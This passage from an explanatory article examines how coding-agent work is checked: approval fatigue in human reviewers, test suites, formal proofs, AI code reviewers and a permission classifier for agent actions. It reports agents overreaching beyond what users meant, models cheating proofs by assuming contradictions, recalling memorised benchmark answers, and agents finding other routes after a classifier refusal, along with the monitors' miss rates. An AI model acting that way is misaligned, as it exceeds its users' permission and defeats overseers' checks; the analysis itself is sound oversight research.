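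The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, though other factors could contribute. For instance, people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

Fatigue can't explain why testers missed so many dangerous commands early in a session. If about five in six got through then, most of the failure was present before 50 prompts had tired anyone. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software, had trouble reading the commands, or cared little about an environment that contained nothing of their own. Shorter sessions or more breaks would help only with the later decline.

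### Three per cent and thirty-nine per cent

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. This difference makes it unlikely that users accept whatever appears on the screen.

This doesn't show that people judge plans well, because nobody recorded how many of the plans or commands were actually bad. If 97% of the commands were harmless and users stopped the rest, a 3% rejection rate would be perfect, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The evidence that people approve commands they should have stopped comes from the tester study, where every planted command was dangerous. Users may also reject a plan without having spotted a danger, because they want a different library or a smaller change, or thought of something new while reading.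 Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach, since a single "no" could mean either.

Still, there are good reasons to expect reviewers to give plans more thought. A plan usually comes once, before the work begins, and is written in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts the information in plans and diffs with that in the most common prompt, a one-line raw command. Some products therefore ask people to approve the plan instead of each step. But a plan leaves much unsaid. The shop's engineer might approve "investigate yesterday's failed payments" without realising that the agent will resend them to the real processor.

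### How far the tester study reaches

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results a week before making auto mode the default for many subscribers, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. The 89% reflects only how often the classifier let dangerous commands through, because the experiment did not measure the share of safe commands it would wrongly block. A useless classifier that rejected every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones.

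The setting may have made people look worse than they are. A developer who could lose a week's work, or a customer database, has more reason to read a prompt than a tester in a disposable environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6%, unless people pay much closer attention when they know the stakes are high, which the study did not test.

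Records from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules they wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than approving each action or letting a model decide.

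None of these experiments measured code review, so the 13.6% is weak evidence of how many bugs reviewers would find in a diff. The same person may also review code and approve agent actions with very different levels of care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, reported approving actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the danger will be enough to make them read the prompts.

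## Tests and proofs

Approval fatigue doesn't affect a test suite, which runs the same checks on the five-hundredth change of the day as on the first. But a suite can detect only the faults its tests trigger, and a proof establishes only the properties someone has stated. Both shift much of the human work from judging each change to deciding in advance what to check.

### Five tests that all pass

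A unit test runs a small piece of the program on a fixed input and compares the outcome with an expected result. For the retry loop, a simulated refusal followed by a confirmation should produce one recorded payment. A passing test shows that the loop works for that sequence of events, but not that it works for any other. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* that testing can usually reveal bugs but can't rule them out, because nobody can run every possible case.

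Even the shop's dozen lines allow more cases than most people would write down. An attempt can end in four ways: a confirmed debit, a refusal, a lost request, or a debit whose reply gets lost. With at most three retries, there are 121 possible sequences: 1 in which the first attempt is confirmed, 3 in which the second is, 9 in which the third is, 27 in which the fourth is, and 81 in which none is. In 58 of these sequences, the customer pays at least twice. In another 32, the customer pays once but the shop records a failed payment.

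An ordinary test suite can miss all 90 failing sequences. Refusals are easy to simulate and come to mind first. If attempts end only in refusals or confirmations, there are five possible sequences: a confirmation on the first, second, third or fourth attempt, or four refusals. The agent could write a test for each, and the loop would pass all five. Together, the tests would execute every line of the loop, giving the suite 100% line coverage, a common measure of thoroughness. Adding lost requests would bring the number of sequences to 31, and the loop would handle all of them correctly, because it fails only when a debit succeeds but the reply is lost.

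### Rules over generated inputs

In property-based testing, an engineer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. The rule here could be that the simulated processor never debits the same order more than once. If each attempt is equally likely to end in any of the four ways, about 34% of random runs break the rule, and the chance that ten runs all miss the fault is about 1.5%. Many such tools then look for a simpler input that still fails. In this case it would be a lost reply followed by a confirmation, which largely explains the fault to an engineer.

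The engineer doesn't have to work out an expected result for each input, but does have to write the generator, the code that produces the inputs. If the generator can't make the processor debit a card and then lose the reply, the loop will pass a million runs without being tested on that case. Random inputs also tend to miss faults that depend on one particular value, such as an order total of exactly zero.

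AI systems can also write generators. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, from 1,006 programming-contest problems. They asked a language model for a program that generates inputs, rather than the inputs themselves, and required a machine-checked proof that the program produces only valid ones. The resulting tests, averaging about 246 per problem, executed 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. That is thorough by the usual measure, line coverage, though the shop's five tests reach 100%.

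### Planting faults

Mutation testing checks how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the suite on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If every test passes, either the suite has a gap or the change did not affect what the program does, and a person may have to work out which.

The shop's five tests would do well in mutation testing. At least one would fail if the tool made the loop continue after a confirmation, or stop after two retries instead of three. But these tools mostly alter existing code, and the agent never wrote an idempotency key for the tool to remove. Once the payments team has added one, deleting it is an obvious fault to plant, and all five tests would still pass. So mutation testing is better at showing that tests don't protect a known fix than at discovering that the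 fix is missing.

The simplest version needs no special tool. A gate can undo the change, keep the new tests and run them on the old code. If they also pass there, they provide no evidence that the change achieved anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Many of those tests may still have been useful for checking that the fix didn't alter the program's results, but they didn't check the claimed improvement. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain on their main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

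### What maintainers turned down

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how often maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem without breaking other functions.

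In the study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any other pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' verdicts, METR concluded that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

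That adjustment is based on 47 patches written by people that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if 60% of a model's patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted 30%, the unadjusted gap would be 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 would raise the acceptance rate to 44% and reduce the gap to 16 points. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2.

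With only 47 human patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error margins. Working back from the published averages gives an adjusted gap of about 16 points if the true figure is 55%, and about 30 if it is 81%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. It also depends on how strict the individual reviewer is. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, and the gap was 23.3 points for one and 43.1 for the other.

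Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- *Code quality*, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions.
- *Damage to other code*, where the patch solved the problem but broke something else.
- *Core functionality*, where the patch had bugs or didn't solve the problem at all.

A company might accept some of the patches rejected for code quality. Patches in the other two categories are false admits by almost any standard, because they passed the tests but the program was wrong. The mix of rejection reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

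The conditions were partly unfair to the models. Each had one attempt, while human contributors can revise their work after feedback. METR says better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that the coding tools people were then excited about ran on later models. It also reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks even a tenfold gap closes quickly at the current pace. Cognition, which sells coding agents, describes a newer test in *Introducing FrontierCode*. It had more than 20 maintainers build tasks from their own projects and define what a mergeable patch would be. According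 to AI Beat (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 13.4% of the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% of a wider set of 150. These results can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks differ and the scores don't separate patches that failed tests from patches that maintainers would dislike. But they suggest that a leading model of mid-2026 still often fell short of what maintainers wanted.

In everyday projects, the difference between AI and human work looks smaller. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares agtents' and humans' requests to change the files that configure servers and networks. Within the same repository, maintainers merged agents' requests less often than human ones, by 4 percentage points when the requests didn't disclose the agent and by about 10 when they did. But merge rates are a crude measure. They reflect a project's habits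 as well as an agent's failures, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which is based on a manual inspection of 717 requests. A merge also doesn't prove quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same repositories. At the time of merging, the agent requests that would need fixing looked almost the same as the other agent requests.

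### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also produce false rejects, and OpenAI found many of them in the benchmark METR used. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the 138 were chosen for their difficulty. The flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the others.

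The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. In a problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that used a different name would fail every test in the file. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description didn't mention. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

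Some models had seen the answers in training, so they passed even tests that require a name the problem doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter name recalled from the project's release notes. Such a test therefore accepts a good solution only from a model that has seen the original.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Besides overly strict tests, the engineers found many that were weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass. They gave weak tests as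 the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent-led review.

METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid work. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work for only one problem. Those patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI had looked for flaws among the hardest problems, so both findings can be true. If OpenAI's finding is closer to the truth, the gap METR reported is somewhat too wide, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This would not affect METR's finding about patches that passed.

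An ordinary company's tests can also reject good code. The tests in both benchmarks came from real projects, where someone had written them to confirm one particular solution. If the shop's suite requires exactly three retries, it will reject a better version that waits longer and tries twice. An agent may then change good code to pass the test, or a team may get used to overriding failed tests.

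### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses a proof to cover every case instead of testing a sample. It has four parts. The specification states precisely what the program must do, usually through preconditions, which describe the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which relate the result to the input. The program is ordinary code. The proof is a machine-readable argument that the code meets the specification. The checker is a program that examines every step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step fails.

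A sound proof checker rejects a proof that contains a mistake, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, even if the proof is a thousand lines long and no person reads it. People have to trust the checker, so its designers try to keep it small.

Three systems, Dafny, Verus and Lean, appear in most of the research on AI-written proofs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both pass mathematical questions to an automatic solver, so the programmer supplies only hints, such as a loop invariant (a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats). Lean normally needs a more explicit proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that, as a result, anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file alone, while a pass in Verus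 is a solver's result that nobody can check outside Verus.

### "No order is charged twice"

To write the payment team's rule formally, let n(o) be the number of times the processor debits the customer for order o. The rule becomes:

for every order o: n(o) ≤ 1

A version of the retry loop with an idempotency key satisfies this, and the proof is short.

1. The program derives a key from the order number and sends the same key with every attempt to charge that order.
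2. The processor debits a card at most once for each key.
3. Therefore n(o) ≤ 1, whichever replies get lost.

The proof covers all 121 sequences at once, and it would still hold if the loop retried a hundred times. The agent's original version has no key, so step 1 is false. No other proof could show that version to be correct, because a lost reply followed by a confirmation gives n(o) = 2.

Now suppose an agent deletes the instruction that charges the card. Then n(o) = 0 for every order, the rule holds, and the proof is even shorter. The shop gives its goods away with a certificate of correctness. A program that attached one and the same key to every order would also satisfy the rule, although only the first customer would ever pay. The specification needs a second condition:

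for every order o: if payable(o), then n(o) = 1

Here payable(o) means that the customer has confirmed the order, the card can cover it, and the processor can handle the charge within the time the shop allows. These conditions must not depend on what the program does. If payable(o) meant that the program had sent a charge and the processor had accepted it, the program that never sends a charge would again satisfy the specification.

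With both conditions in place, a program could still charge every customer one cent, or charge someone who never confirmed an order. The team can exclude these errors too, by stating the amount and requiring n(o) = 0 for unconfirmed orders. But no checker can certify that the list of conditions is complete, because that would require comparing it with everything people want, and they haven't written all of that down.

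Researchers run into the same difficulty with simpler programs. For *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts write specifications for 77 textbook algorithms. For some of the hardest, they formally checked that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. A sorting specification, for instance, must require the output to contain the same items as the input. Otherwise a program can ignore its input and return any sorted list. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function meant to find the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only a non-negative result, a function that always returns 0 passes.

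Step 2 of the proof has a different weakness because it is an assumption about another company's system. If the processor deletes keys after a day and the shop's nightly job resends a charge older than that, a customer can pay twice even though the proof contains no error.

### Success rates from 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models 6,861 specifications in the three systems and asked for a program with a proof for each, a task they call "vericoding". The widely quoted results of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. Individual models did considerably worse. Zhao and colleagues used fewer but harder tasks, with matching specifications in all three systems.

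| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine models, Bursuc and colleagues | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Best single model, Bursuc and colleagues | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, Zhao and colleagues | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Zhao and colleagues | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The last two rows count only solutions that an AI judge also accepted as using the algorithm the task named. Before that filter, Gemini-3 Flash scored 55.8% in Dafny. Some of the solutions it removed cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others used correct but simpler algorithms, which a company might be happy with.

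Adding a proof to a finished program is easier than writing both. DafnyBench is a set of 782 tasks of the easier kind. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result on it was 68% in June 2024, and that the best single model they tested in 2025 scored 89%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for an agent that uses the verifier's error messages to revise its proof.

The contest problems in VeriContest are harder, and Xie and colleagues split the work into stages. Proofs looked like the main obstacle. GPT-5.5, the strongest of ten models, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, adequate specifications for 57.2% and accepted proofs for 13.8%. It did all three from the problem description alone for only 6.8%.

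Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues at a company called Asymptotic translated 1,007 VeriContest problems and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and practise freely in between, while the earlier models had a single attempt. To see how much this mattered, the company also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The newer model and the repeated attempts probably both helped. The Verus proofs may have helped too, since they had been public since May, although no Lean versions existed for the model to have memorised.

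Asymptotic was testing its own product, but the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever sells the product. The type of problem is a more important limit. Contest programs are short and self-contained, and the company still had to re-encode 27 of them before its tools could handle them. A payment service depends on a network, a database and a processor, and someone has to describe how these behave before the service can be verified. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far the result applies to customers' code, where nobody supplies the specification.

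### Who checks the specification

If a proof costs about a dollar, the specification becomes the part most likely to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it computes the right answer. Most of the programs were right, since 92.6% passed ordinary tests, but Dafny's acceptance was not evidence of that.

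The same researchers built a system that requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the programs. A more direct check suggests that the specifications are a problem. Of 1,316 programs that had both a proof and a clean test result, only 535 met VeriContest's full criteria, which include running the specification against correct and incorrect outputs.

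Human experts also miss gaps in specifications. At least two experts reviewed each problem in VeriContest, but Xie and colleagues then found 60 incomplete specifications using a form of mutation testing. They planted faults in the reference programs, collected the wrong outputs and checked whether each specification rejected them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for each if the number is absent, but its specification had allowed the answer −9 and −8. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the originals.

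AI systems already do part of this checking. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated specifications against VeriContest's test suites, which settled 658 of the 1,007. An AI agent compared many of the remaining 349 with the expert-written originals and found none wrong or weakened. But comparing a translation with an original is much easier than deciding whether the original expresses what a customer wanted. GPT-5.5's score of 57% on writing specifications suggests that models were still unreliable at the harder task in mid-2026.

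People leave some requirements out of a specification because they take them for granted. The agent in *AxDafny* produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest tasks. When these programs were translated into Python and run on the contest's tests, six passed, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Python's slowness may explain some of these failures, but the specifications also didn't require speed. Similarly, the shop's two conditions allow a checkout page that keeps the customer waiting for forty seconds.

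Reading specifications instead of code may save reviewers only a little time when the code is intricate. In VeriContest, the longest specification has 220 lines and the longest program has 334. Reviewers would at least not have to read the proofs, which run to 1,769 lines. The payment rule is a better case for reading specifications, because its few lines apply to every later change to the service. Someone from the payments team should still test the rule against a list of bad outcomes, such as a double charge, a missing charge and a charge of one cent, and add a condition for each one the rule allows.

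## AI models as reviewers

Someone has to specify in advance what a test suite or proof checker should check, but an AI reviewer can start with only the change and a general instruction to look for problems. It might flag the shop's retry loop for lacking an idempotency key, which payment systems usually need, even if nobody on the payments team has written that rule down. But it lacks the guarantee of a proof and the consistency of a test, so it can miss an obvious fault, report one that doesn't exist, or give two different verdicts on the same change.

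### Advising and deciding

An AI model can review a change as an adviser, which comments and leaves the decision to a person, or as a decider, which approves or blocks the change itself. Its errors have different consequences in each role. If an adviser reports a fault that isn't there, an engineer wastes some time checking the comment, and if it misses a fault, the engineer may still find it. If a decider makes the same mistakes, it blocks a good change or lets a bad one take effect, and perhaps no person ever looks at the change.

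CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to help the people who graded ChatGPT's answers, was an early adviser for AI-written code. It followed 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues, who trained models to write critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how CriticGPT was trained. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what was wrong, they could tell a critique that had found the bug from one that merely sounded plausible. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

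CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. When the code contained errors that a model had made unprompted, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They contributed mainly by deleting its comments, and added their own less often.

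CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't look at other files. Given the retry loop, it could have warned that repeating a charge is risky, but it couldn't have opened the function that contacts the card processor to see whether the request includes a key.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's Codex model for reviewing code, which can read the whole repository and run code. When given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems in recent changes to open-source projects but also raised many false alarms. It found more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the repository and run code, and dedicated training improved the results further. Such a reviewer can check whether a retry loop charges a customer twice by simulating a lost reply and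 counting the charges.

The team deliberately gave up some detection to reduce false alarms, on the grounds that developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. It wants the reviewer to post the comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comment that the retry loop can charge customers twice would save 600 minutes of handling refunds if correct. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm loses trust equivalent to another 20 minutes. If the comment has a 50% chance of being correct, its expected value is 300 − 10 − 10 = 280 minutes. It is worth posting whenever that chance is above about 5%. A comment about a confusing variable name might save 3 minutes and take 1 minute to check. With the same 20-minute penalty for a false alarm, the reviewer should post it only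 if it is at least 91% likely to be right.

The formula suits an adviser because it accounts for the time a person spends checking a comment. It also assigns a value of zero when the reviewer makes no comment, whether the code is sound or contains a bug that the reviewer wasn't sure enough to mention. Engineers should therefore not read the absence of comments as approval, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

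The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If each Codex pull request that drew comments received exactly one, about 17% of all the Codex pull requests would change as a result.

These figures suggest that developers find many of the comments useful, but the figures are only a rough measure of accuracy. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or follow a mistaken one because that is quicker than arguing. Developers often make the changes with Codex's help, so acting on a comment may take little thought. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

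### Why checking can be cheaper than writing

Writing a correct change may require a model to explore the code, try several designs and discard most of them. A reviewer needs only one failing case to show that a change is wrong. For the retry loop, that case could be a lost reply followed by a confirmation, and a reviewer who suspects a case like this can test it in a few steps.

This advantage applies only to finding faults. To establish that the loop has none, a reviewer would have to consider all 121 sequences of events or find a general argument that covers them. Easy checking is therefore more useful to an adviser, which only has to point out problems, than to a decider, which also has to recognise when a change is safe.

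OpenAI tested a newer AI reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much text the newer reviewer could generate. Even when limited to a small fraction of the text the writing model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Letting it generate more text mainly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. The reviewer could not get credit for finding new problems, because nobody had confirmed them.

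OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code, and keeps them separate from the reviewer that developers use. During training, a false alarm wastes a little computation, while a missed bug can reward the model for bad code, so an over-sensitive check is acceptable. The check can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what a correct answer must do. A deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intent from incomplete descriptions, and its false alarms waste people's time and reduce their trust.

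Using the same AI reviewer to check code changes and to train the model that writes them could make both the reviews and the training worse. If the reviewer is over-sensitive, the model might learn to write stilted, overcautious code to satisfy it. Developers would then have to work with that code as well as deal with the reviewer's false alarms.

### Review agents in public projects

Outside evidence is less favourable to AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from a public collection of agent-written changes. No review agent had approved or rejected a request by itself, so all of them were advisers. The main comparison covers requests that received comments but no formal verdict.

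| Who commented | Requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't replace human reviewers. That may be right, but the difference in merge rates is weak evidence for it. People may comment mainly on requests they already find promising, and a request that only a bot has commented on may be one that nobody wanted, in which case the bot had no effect on the outcome.

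The study also looked for comments about serious problems such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. In 60.2% of the 98 closed requests that only agents had reviewed, at most about three comments in ten were of this kind. The researchers see this low share as a reason projects abandoned the requests, but they didn't calculate the same share for merged requests, where it may have been just as low. The agents were also a mixed group. The one with the most closed requests, 36 of the 98, posts alerts from GitHub's security scanning, which relies largely on fixed rules.

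An earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite used a measure closer to OpenAI's. It found that developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of review agents' comments, depending on the agent. OpenAI's 46% and 53% are far higher than the rates for those agents, which could reflect a better reviewer, its preference for fewer comments, or different projects and ways of counting.

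AI reviewers may do especially badly when a fault depends on local knowledge. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested them on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. Two products that wrote detailed reviews still found less than 4% of what human reviewers had flagged. Relying on an AI reviewer alone is a poor choice for these files, because mistakes in them carry over into later changes.

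### Anthropic's permission classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions one at a time and decides whether each can go ahead. In the March 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files, searching and editing files inside the project didn't require the classifier's approval. Most other actions did, including shell commands and requests to websites, unless a narrow rule already allowed them.

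The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because a file or web page might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When it received only the agent's actions, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

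This design can leave the classifier without information it needs. If the shop's agent tried to resend yesterday's failed charges, the classifier would have the command and the user's request to investigate the failures, but not the processor's records showing that some of those charges had gone through.

Each decision had up to two stages. In the first, the model gave a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flagged the action, the same model considered the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so Anthropic used the slower reasoning only on the few that were flagged.

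In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced the share blocked to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the March error rates apply. The fractions below are averages over many such batches.

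| | 9,990 ordinary actions | 10 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage flags | about 849 | 9.3 |
| Second stage clears | about 809 | 1.0 |
| Blocked in the end | about 40 | 8.3 |
| Allowed in the end | about 9,950 | 1.7 |

The classifier blocks about 48 actions, and only about eight of them are dangerous. It rarely blocks an ordinary action, but ordinary actions are so much more common that most blocks are false alarms. A person who had to examine every block would soon learn to expect a false alarm. Anthropic instead returned the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually found another way. A person became involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

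The one or two dangerous actions that get through matter more, but their number is uncertain. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The same mistake could let the shop's agent resend failed payments if the classifier treated "investigate the failed payments"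 as permission to do so.

### Later versions and other tests

Anthropic has since revised the classifier. By August 2026 it also received information about whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, along with rules about confidential data. Users can edit parts of its policy. Anthropic has published results from several test sets, which measure different things:

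| Dangerous actions in the test | Published | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands, the test that also involved paid testers | August 2026 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | August 2026 | 12% before revision, 7% after |

The 11% doesn't show an improvement on the 17%, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while judging the real cases often depended on what the user had meant. Only the Apollo figures compare the classifier before and after a revision. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

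Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios involving servers and deployments. Some of these actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. The test therefore measured the whole system, not just the classifier, on the kind of case it handles worst, so the 81% doesn't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. The result does suggest that a vague request is a poor basis for approving actions automatically.

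OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work freely. OpenAI's documentation stresses that the reviewer replaces the human approver without enlarging the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

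The sample can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved, but people approve almost everything, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgement. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

### Deciding on whole patches

A finished patch can be harder to judge than a single command. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude models had to accept or reject 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were labelled wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the code, run commands and write tests.

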